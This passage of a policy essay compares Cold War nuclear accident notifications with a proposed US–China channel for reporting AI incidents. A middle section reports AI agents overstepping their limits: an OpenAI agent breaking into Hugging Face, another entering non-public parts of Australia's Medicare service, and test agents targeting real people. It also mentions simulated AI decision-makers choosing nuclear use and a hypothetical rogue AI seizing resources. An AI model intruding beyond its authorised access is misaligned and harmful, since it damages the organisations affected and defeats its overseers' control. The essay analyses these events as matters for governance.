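But by Sunday afternoon the authorities knew enough to move nearly 50,000 people out of Pripyat. They could have told other governments that a reactor was releasing dangerous amounts of radiation, even if they couldn't yet say how much or why. The embassies and the hotline were open. So the authorities may have been unable to warn other governments in the first hours, but on the second day they were mostly unwilling to.

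Governments responded by writing a treaty unusually fast. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, and it took effect a month later. A country that has a reactor accident must immediately tell any country that may be affected the time, place and nature of the accident, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

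The duty applies only when radiation may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety, so this agreement also lets the country where an accident happened, which may have a reason to hide it, decide first whether it must be reported. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of the metal ruthenium. Scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its facilities were responsible. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so even a government that knew about a leak could have argued that the convention did not require a report.

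### The submarine fire off Bermuda

In October 1986, the Soviet government disclosed a nuclear accident much faster than it had disclosed Chernobyl five months earlier. Leaking fuel had caused an explosion on 3 October in a missile tube on K-219, a submarine carrying about 30 nuclear warheads in the Atlantic. According to National Security Archive (2016), Moscow had never before publicly reported an accident of this kind immediately after it happened.

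The notice may not have come "immediately". The Archive says the Americans heard on 3 October, but Reagan (1986) recorded the news under 4 October in *Diary Entry*. Secretary of State George Shultz said the notice had come 24 hours after the fire and called that "pretty good", according to The Harvard Crimson (1986). The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that Gorbachev's message reached Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency announced the accident.

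Reagan thought "Chernobyl had an effect", and Shultz agreed. The Soviet leaders had other reasons too. Gorbachev was due to meet Reagan in Iceland a week later, and the crippled submarine was on the surface, where American aircraft could watch it.

The submarine sank on 6 October. According to that day's Politburo (1986) transcript, Gorbachev was pleased that the quick notice had brought thanks and an offer of help from Reagan, and he proposed handling the sinking the same way. But those at the meeting also worried that the Americans might raise the wreck and learn from it. A navy commander said the submarine was an old design with no new secrets and that the crew had removed the codes, but could not say what had happened to some punch cards in a special safe.

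The leaders then weakened the warning in the notice. Gorbachev first suggested saying that some radioactive contamination was possible at great depth. He then proposed "Experts are studying the consequences of the loss of the boat", which Premier Nikolai Ryzhkov preferred. By the end of the meeting Gorbachev wanted the notice to rule out contamination altogether, although the navy commander had just explained that corrosion would slowly release a limited amount on the seabed. Gorbachev also wanted to mention Soviet plans for the wreck, to discourage the Americans from trying to salvage it.

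All four conditions seem to have held for the main message, that a submarine was in trouble and this was not an attack. The details were less reliable. The transcript does not mention the 1971 agreement, so the case is better evidence that Soviet leaders had changed their minds about secrecy than that the agreement was working.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any previously launched from that site. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm.

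Norway had given notice of the launch and of the areas where parts might fall. Podvig thinks the alarm most likely occurred because the notice never reached the radar operators, and perhaps never reached their command centre.

This was a failure of availability between offices in Russia, rather than between Norway and Russia. Norway was willing to send the notice, and nobody had any reason to disbelieve it. A faster line to Moscow would not have helped if the office that received the notice didn't forward it. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

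The danger was probably smaller than popular accounts suggest. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the portable terminal for authorising nuclear use, to talk to military leaders. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials first showed Yeltsin the terminal the day after the launch. Even if the story is true, the leaders could at that stage have sent only a preliminary command, which makes it technically possible to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything.

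### Notices that survived the quarrels

Washington and Moscow had different reasons for wanting the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which carry their routine notices. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) explains that the Americans worried about misunderstandings and about third parties starting a nuclear war, while Soviet leaders were more afraid of a direct conflict with a stronger United States. These fears were compatible enough for the two governments to sign the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* in September 1987.

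The American centre has a State Department director and a senior military deputy, while the Russian centre is in the defence ministry. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh suggest copying the American arrangement for AI. The two governments intended to manage crises through the hotline and diplomats, not the centres.

The 1971 agreement required notice only of missile launches towards the other country. The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (U.S. Department of State), signed in May 1988, extended this duty to all long-range ballistic missiles launched from land or submarines. At least 24 hours before a launch, the launching country's centre sends the other centre the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land.

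The two countries have kept exchanging these notices through several bad periods in relations. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the notifications the treaty required. But it said it would keep giving launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that the two countries were still exchanging them as of May 2026.

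*What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (Saradzhyan, 2020) lists thirteen US–Russian arrangements for avoiding accidents and building confidence. The two governments had suspended only two by January 2020, both of them working groups. Cancelling a meeting is a visible protest that gives up little. If Russia stopped announcing its missile tests, they would look more like attacks, and Russia would also lose the American notices.

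### The cyber line to Moscow

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on measures to prevent what the White House called "a misunderstood cyber incident" from causing a crisis. Technical teams would exchange data about threats to important computer systems. If an attack appeared to come from the other country's territory, officials could ask about it through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A separate voice line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

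After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the US and Russia stopped holding meetings of their cybersecurity working group. The link between the centres remained, and Washington used it on 31 October 2016, about a week before the US presidential election, to warn Russia about its hacking and interference. Saradzhyan says Obama used the leaders' hotline for this, while Walker and Facini say it was the cyber line. Press reports at the time described the warning as sent over the centres' link, which supports Walker and Facini.

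American officials described Moscow's reply as noncommittal. Publicly, Russia denied interfering.

People still disagree about whether the warning worked. That December, Obama said the United States had seen no further tampering with the election process after he told Putin in September to stop. Nobody is known to have changed any votes. But until just before election day, WikiLeaks kept publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen. It is also unclear whether Russia ever planned to alter the vote count. If it didn't, the warning can't have prevented it from doing so.

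Even if the warnings did deter something, the October message may not have been the reason. The CIA director had already warned the head of Russia's security service in August, Obama had spoken to Putin in September, and the US government had publicly accused Russia on 7 October.

The message arrived and Russia answered it, so the line was available and both governments were willing to use it, at least in a narrow sense. Russia may not have believed that the United States would punish further interference, which would be a failure of credibility. But the cyber line was meant for clearing up misunderstandings, and by then both governments probably understood what Russia was doing, so a better channel would not have made Russian officials admit it.

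### The cyber line to Beijing

In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its own companies. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. This hotline has a much narrower purpose than one for stopping a cyberattack between two militaries.

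Miller dates this line to 2016. Walker and Facini include it in their 2022 atlas but report no use of it. Their table dates it to the 1990s, probably by mistake, since the document they cite is from 2016.

There is no record of anyone trying the line, so it is impossible to say which condition failed, or whether any did. Police and technical officials may have used it without publicity, or they may have found email and ordinary meetings good enough. American officials may not have wanted to reveal how they had traced a Chinese intrusion, or Chinese officials may not have wanted to answer questions about one. The line's existence is therefore very weak evidence that the two governments can discuss a serious cyber incident.

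### Do narrow channels overcome embarrassment?

These cases seem to show both that routine, narrow, technical channels survive political quarrels and that governments hide anything that exposes a mistake or a secret capability. An example with invented numbers shows how both could be true.

Suppose that admitting an accident does a government 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. If it stays silent, it suffers no harm unless others find out, in which case it suffers 20 units because they also blame it for the cover-up. If the probability of discovery is *d*, the expected harm from silence is 20*d*, so the government does better by admitting the accident when *d* is above 50%.

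Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a rival will mistake the accident for an attack, causing a loss of 40, and that a warning would prevent this. The expected loss from silence is then 20*d* + 4, so telling the rival is better if *d* is above 30%. A government loses almost nothing by admitting a planned missile test, so it should give notice even if discovery is unlikely.

This fits most of the record. A false alarm inside a command centre is easy to hide and gives the rival nothing to misread, so the government has little reason to report it. A smoking submarine near American aircraft is almost impossible to hide. Chernobyl fits less well, because fallout from such a large fire was bound to reach other countries. Soviet officials may have misjudged the chance of discovery, or kept quiet out of habit without considering it. That experience would then have led them to expect discovery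 the next time.

A government that hacks deliberately can often deny it even after investigators have traced the operation, so discovery does it less harm than in the example. It also knows that it acted on purpose and can't explain the operation away as an accident.

| Case | Did the other side get a warning? | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarms, 1978 and 1983 | None on public record | Perhaps willingness |
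| Chernobyl, 1986 | Only after Sweden detected the fallout | Capacity at first, then willingness |
| Submarine K-219, 1986 | Yes, within about a day | None for the main message |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Yes, but not the radar operators | Availability inside Russia |
| US message to Russia, 2016 | Yes, and Russia replied | Perhaps credibility |
| US–China cyber line | No use on public record | Unknown |

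The missile notices may have survived because they are easy to send. A state can send one without admitting fault, and doing so protects the sender. The maritime safety talks with China were also narrow and technical, but that did not protect them.

None of these cases involved a government reporting its own embarrassing accident over a routine link during a political quarrel, which would be a much harder test. Gorbachev's report on K-219 is the closest, but it was a message from one leader to another during preparations for a summit.

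The K-219 case suggests that a government can warn another about an accident without admitting what went wrong. Moscow could say where the submarine was and that it posed no threat without explaining what had happened in the missile tube or listing what was still on board. A form that asked only for the time, place and immediate danger would make an accident less damaging to report. But it would also leave the other government dependent on a summary from officials who might be deciding how much of the bad news to leave out, as on 6 October 1986.

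## How would a crisis over an AI incident differ?

Gorbachev's navy could tell him where its submarine was and roughly what had gone wrong. After an AI incident, the responsible government may know much less. The system may belong to a private company, which may itself need weeks to work out what the system did.

At least four kinds of event could start a crisis:

- A military autonomous system malfunctions near the other side's forces.
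- A civilian AI model enters another country's networks although nobody ordered it to.
- A third party uses AI to carry out an attack that looks like a state's.
- One country suddenly gains a capability that threatens the other, such as a way to break widely used codes.

| Trigger | Availability | Willingness | Capacity to answer | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military malfunction | There may be only minutes to send a message | Both sides want to avoid a clash | Operators may have lost contact with the system | Better if the owner lets the other side destroy it |
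| Model enters foreign networks | Lines work, but the company has to tell its government | The company and its government fear blame | Nobody may know yet what the model did | The owner can prove the model is its own, but not that nobody ordered the intrusion |
| Third-party attack | Lines work | The victim may not want to ask | The suspected government may know nothing | A guilty government would deny it too |
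| Sudden capability | Lines work, unless the discovery weakens their encryption | A warning gives away an advantage | A few researchers have the facts | The receiver can't check how limited the capability is |

### A drone out of control

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagines an American autonomous system that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military might want to tell China that the system's actions are unintended.

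A crisis over an AI incident might leave very little time to communicate. A drone flying at 200 km/h reaches a destroyer 20 km away in six minutes, while the agreement on the Defense Telephone Link allows 48 hours for a response. A nearby officer could radio the destroyer directly, as an American crew radioed the Chinese ship that took their underwater drone in 2016.

If the officer has lost contact with the drone, they can't say where it is going, but they could still say that it is out of control and offer to let the destroyer shoot it down. This offer is easier to believe than a plain reassurance, because the United States would lose the drone if China accepted. It would also reveal a fault, and the Chinese navy might recover the wreck and study it. The officer would need advance permission to make the offer, since there would be no time to ask Washington during the incident.

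Radio could also be too slow if both sides used automated weapons. Suppose each side's system takes five seconds to respond to the other's last move. Together they could make twelve moves in a minute, before an officer had finished reading out a warning. Only limits built into the systems beforehand could help at that point, though leaders could still use a hotline to prevent a second round.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments are unlikely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, but that AI-guided weapons could leave people less time to decide. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. Missiles that manoeuvre around sensors could cut this to less than ten minutes, and the speed of the hotline would then matter again.

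### Three incidents in 2026

Civilian models have already entered other organisations' networks without being told to. These incidents lasted hours or days, and most of the delay afterwards came from people noticing, investigating and deciding whom to tell.

In July 2026 an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. CTech, citing Reuters, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible or who was running it, according to the software company Elcomsoft. OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke about it around 20 July, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility the next day.

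OpenAI had found suspicious activity on its own side and contacted Hugging Face to have some access shut off. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already shut it off, which was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the break-in. Until then, each company knew only part of what had happened. An American AI company and a Chinese power company might have no such contact. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that even researchers from the two countries have fewer and fewer chances to meet.

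OpenAI's first announcement was also incomplete. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported three days later that the company had promised a fuller account but given no date. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. The announcement and its updates name several outside advisers but do not name any government that OpenAI had notified. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later reported that the company had seen warning signs weeks before the break-in.

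In June, while researching medical spending, another OpenAI agent had entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
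| 19 June | The agent enters the service | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber and AI safety officials hear of it | 92 |
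| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) covers the public announcement.

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of old runs, then took at least 29 days to write to Australia. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for nearly 36 hours. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. Albanese still raised "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and questioned the delay, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public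 Data* (2026).

The case is partly encouraging because OpenAI reported something that Australia might never have found. Services Australia began investigating only after it read the email. But Australia is an American ally, and a company might hesitate much longer before writing to a Chinese ministry. Officials in Canberra also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. In a similar case involving China, Beijing might learn about an intrusion from a company's website while Washington was still drafting its message.

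The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported its own incident much faster. It found that between 25 and 28 July, agents had acted beyond the limits of the test 19 times, in 10 of 122 test runs. Most of these cases came from one agent using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reports that the agents had targeted real people and organisations, and that the institute began investigating within an hour of discovering this. The institute ended the tests and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

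| Incident | Time until the responsible organisation knew | Further time until it told a government |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 9 days | Not public |
| Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| UK test | Up to 3 days | Same day |

The institute may have reported faster partly because it was watching a small number of tests that it knew were risky, whereas OpenAI was searching a huge archive. The institute was also telling its own government, which is much easier than telling a foreign one. The difference in speed therefore may not mean that public bodies report incidents faster than companies do.

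### A model intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose an American company's AI agent enters the network of a Chinese power company during a test. The times in the left-hand column are all estimates, and in this scenario the American side moves much faster than OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

| Hour (estimate) | Event | Nearest real comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the network | – |
| 2 | Chinese engineers notice and start shutting it out | The Hugging Face intrusion ended on its third day |
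| 4 | They trace it to American servers and alert Beijing | Hugging Face couldn't identify the operator |
| 8 | Officials in Beijing discuss whether this is an American attack | – |
| 10 | The American company realises what its agent has done and stops it | About 9 days for Hugging Face |
| 16 | Its executives call the US government | At least 29 days for Medicare |
| 19 | US officials have checked that no American agency was involved, and send a message | Australia took 36 hours just to find the email |
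| 25 | Officials in Beijing with authority to reply ask for evidence | About 24 hours for the two militaries to talk in 2009 |
| 72 | The company can list what else its agent did | OpenAI was still adding details a week after its announcement |

Beijing spends eleven hours considering its response without an explanation from Washington. A faster line would barely help, because sending the message takes only a few minutes of the nineteen hours. The main constraint is Washington's ability to answer, since nobody in the United States knows there is anything to explain until hour 10.

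Beijing could shorten the wait by asking Washington for an explanation. Suppose it does so at hour 4, and US officials ask the main AI companies to check their records. If the right company finds its agent within four hours and officials need three more to prepare an answer, the explanation arrives at hour 11 instead of hour 19. But a government that thinks it is under attack may not want to reveal what it has detected.

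Washington would also need to know which companies to ask and have someone who could understand their answers. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. If officials wait for the company to finish investigating, their message may come too late, but if they reassure the other side early, they may have to correct what they said. The Kennedys stopped using a go-between over false assurances about Cuba, and an honest mistake about an AI system could do similar damage.

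### "It was our model, not us"

Washington would claim that the agent was American, that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and that the agent had stopped. China could check the first claim by comparing the American company's records with the power company's. If the times and addresses matched, the agent almost certainly belonged to the American company.

The other claims are harder to prove. The company could hand over the agent's instructions, but Beijing couldn't be sure that they were complete, or that an intelligence agency hadn't asked for the "test". Another copy of the agent could still be running. Sharing full records would also show a rival how capable the model was and where its safeguards had failed.

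The timing of an admission may therefore matter more than its wording. A government behind a secret operation would rarely admit that the intruder was American before China had found out. Once China had traced it, both a guilty and an innocent government would call it an accident. Suppose Beijing starts out 70% confident that the intrusion was accidental. With invented probabilities, Bayes' rule gives:

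| When Washington calls it an accident | Chance of this message if it was an accident | Chance if it was deliberate | Beijing's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before China traces the intrusion | 60% | 5% | 97% |
| After China traces it | 95% | 80% | 73% |

In the top row, Beijing's confidence is (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05), or about 0.97. The late explanation barely changes Beijing's mind, even if it is true.

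An early admission would become less convincing if governments began to use it as cover. If 30% of deliberate operations came with a prepared confession, Beijing's confidence after an early admission would be only 82%. Washington could add information that would help China, such as a list of every Chinese system the agent had entered, so that China could secure them. A government that was spying would be reluctant to share such a list.

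### When someone else is behind the attack

AI could make it harder to tell a criminal's attack from a state's. Suppose states carry out 80 attacks of a certain sophistication each year and criminals carry out 20. An investigator who knows only how sophisticated an attack was can be 80% confident that a state was responsible. If AI lets criminals carry out 80 such attacks too, that confidence falls to 50%.

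Even after identifying the model, investigators would still need to find out who had run it and whether a government had ordered its use, because criminals anywhere can download a Chinese model or pay for access to an American one.

The suspected government may have no useful answer. It can say that it knows of no operation of its own, but it may need days to check with all its secret services, and it would probably say the same if it were guilty. It would be more convincing if it offered to examine computers on its territory and share what it found, since the victim could compare the results with its own evidence.

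Xiao thinks misuse by terrorists and criminals is the best area for early cooperation, since neither government wants them to have these capabilities. But suspicion is already high. In November 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry rejected a British warning that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). A government that expected such attacks would find a Chinese denial hard to believe.

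### A discovery that nobody wants to explain

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

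Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. As of 5 December, there was no public report on whether Washington had told Beijing before the announcements. A 3 December article by the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网's *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026), relied on Reuters, but that does not show what Chinese officials had heard in private.

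Washington had reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed warning would help China protect its own secrets and might help Chinese researchers find the same weaknesses. Public advice to adopt newer codes reveals less and still helps anyone who follows it, including people in China.

That advice was hard to interpret. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer codes. The same day, it and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Many people still took the news to mean that current encryption was at risk (Segal 2026, *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*). The price of bitcoin fell, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026) describes even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger.

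The two statements can be consistent, because information that must stay secret for decades needs protection sooner than ordinary web traffic does. But a suspicious Chinese official could have concluded that Washington was hurrying to protect itself while playing down the danger to everyone else. A private explanation might have helped if Beijing had believed it.

Proving a capability is easier than proving its limits. China could create a new code key, send it to the United States and ask the Americans to break it. If they succeeded, they would prove their capability without revealing their method. If they failed, China would not know whether they were unable to break it or were pretending. So the United States has no simple way to prove that a discovery is less dangerous than China fears.

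A breakthrough could also make surprise more valuable. In Schelling's example, if a new capability raised the value of surprise from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of attack each side could tolerate would fall from 50% to 20%. Each government would have more reason to fear the other, even though neither had become more hostile. A serious weakness in encryption might also make leaders doubt messages on their hotline, depending on which codes it used.

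### What simulations have tested

In a King's College London study, AI models made the decisions in simulated international crises. According to AI Frontiers, the models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. This is a good reason not to let such models make those decisions, but it is little evidence of how human leaders would handle an AI incident.

Crisis Group's shootdown exercise is more relevant, although it didn't involve AI. The Chinese players at least knew the shootdown was an accident, whereas in an AI incident the team that had to explain the event might not know what had happened.

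An exercise could test this by giving the facts to a third team playing the company. The organisers could let the company call its government after two hours in some rounds and two days in others, then compare how often the victim retaliated first. They could also vary whether the opening message admitted uncertainty or offered a confident explanation that later proved wrong. However, the players would know that no real power grid was at risk.

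### Would leaders be more willing to talk?

An AI system that neither government controls could threaten both. Ruhl imagines a civilian AI in a third country that starts acquiring resources on world stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to work together, and neither would have to admit fault. This resembles the Cold War cases in which each superpower needed the other's help with an ally.

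Both governments say they take the danger seriously. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order and a memorandum on AI security, and in July Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control". In September China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep communicating with the United States through their AI dialogue, Xinhua reported. In November the ministry rejected the British accusation but described AI cyber risks as a challenge all countries share.

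Rivalry between the US and China would give AI companies a commercial reason to hide a serious incident, because if either country admitted one, the other could use it to justify a new ban. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called this "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Xiao reports that the US treasury secretary had floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. A Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

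There is also no agreed point at which an incident becomes serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites the writer Christopher LaRoche, who warns that this could lead one side to mistake a technical failure for an attack. The lack of a threshold also gives an embarrassed government an excuse to delay reporting.

Shared fear should make leaders most willing to talk while a dangerous system is still running. But the two companies first spoke about a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, and OpenAI wrote to Australia nearly three months after the Medicare intrusion. If a US–China incident followed the same pattern, the governments would mostly be arguing about blame, and Beijing has often preferred silence in such disputes. Faster detection might therefore make leaders more willing to talk, as well as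 better able to answer. Fear could also outlast the incident if neither government was sure that the system had stopped.

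## What does the US–China channel for AI incidents provide?

So far the channel is mostly an agreement to set one up, which the United States and China reached in September 2026. By mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert. It is also unclear whether either country can send a message through it yet.

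### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed in California the previous November. Ruhl warned a few weeks later that the diplomats would need practical measures quickly "if they want to be more than a talk shop". In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow commitment did not require either government to tell the other about accidents. No second round of the Geneva talks followed, and Xiao pointed out in September 2026 that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI.

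Interest revived in 2026. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, link Washington's renewed interest to Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model, which also worried Chinese experts. Beijing had its own reasons for interest. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control" as a particular concern.

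When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would also discuss a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks. The first official AI talks took place about four months later.

Bessent made the American proposal to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on 20 September. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen. China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. On 24 September its commerce ministry said only that the two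 sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The two governments announced the agreement a day or two later. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese statement followed on the 26th. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both.

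| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. If officials used that definition, the channel would exclude every incident so far. Nobody in Washington seems to intend this, but the two sides will need a shared definition before they can write a reporting form.

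Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported that the channel "will also be set up" and listed the planned military memorandum on crisis communication separately. The public terms don't make clear which of the two would cover a military drone that stopped responding to its operators' commands. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups that came out of it.

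Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not mention these topics.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the commitment more narrowly, as covering major military operations. Even the narrower version goes further than the Lima statement. But a drone can still malfunction on a patrol that a human approved, so the two countries still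 need a way to report accidents. AsiaOne's account of the interview does not mention the incident channel.

It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 24 November, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as set for that month. Officials may have met quietly afterwards, the governments may have treated the leaders' meeting as the dialogue, or the talks may have been delayed. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

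### Which incidents would count?

In September Bessent spoke of incidents that amount to national security events, and in November he spoke of "serious" incidents. Under either description, a government could include or exclude almost any incident. The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement had the same weakness.

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident more strictly, as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused. The event must also endanger life or property so badly that it needs "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

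This threshold would keep trivial messages out of the channel, but it would probably also have excluded OpenAI's intrusions into Hugging Face and Medicare, since neither needed a large-scale emergency response. But an unexplained American agent inside a Chinese government system could alarm Beijing even if it did no damage. How hostile an event looks matters at least as much for preventing a crisis between two governments as how much harm it does, and a threshold based on harm doesn't account for that.

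In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries need shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. The case for this is strong, because an official with a written rule can report an incident without first deciding how embarrassing it is.

Shared criteria also have a cost that the proposals don't discuss, which is that they make silence look worse. Suppose Washington finds a Chinese AI agent in an American network and starts out 70% confident that it got there by accident. A day passes without an alert. With invented numbers, and assuming that China would never report a deliberate attack, Bayes' rule gives:

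| Share of accidents China reports within a day | Washington's confidence in an accident after a day of silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 19% |

In the last row, confidence is (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3), or about 0.19. So the more reliable the channel normally is, the more a missing alert suggests guilt. But the Chinese government might have sent no alert because the company hadn't noticed the incident yet, just as OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare intrusion for weeks. The criteria would therefore need to measure the time allowed for an alert from when a government learns of an incident, not from when it begins. It would also help if either side could ask a question and accept "we don't know yet" as an answer.

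### What the proposed designs would fix

Ruhl suggested in 2024 that the two governments could either build a dedicated AI hotline or formally agree to discuss AI incidents over their existing hotlines. The second, cheaper option would add little availability, since those lines already work, but it would make clear to the people answering them that AI was part of their job. Ruhl knew that China had ignored earlier lines and took this unwillingness as a reason to build a shared habit of using them.

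Ruhl also proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 agreement. Each side would notify the other of major training runs, in which a company builds a new model, and of new military systems that use AI. The idea borrows from missile launch notices, which protect the sender by making the other side less likely to mistake a launch for an attack. The analogy is imperfect because nobody mistakes a training run for an attack, and announcing one gives a competitor useful information. Ruhl could cite as precedent a US rule that required companies to report such runs to their own government, but Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

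Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing forum more than a line. It would have four jobs:

- agreeing on definitions of AI risks and incidents
- sharing information routinely, including about each country's own rules
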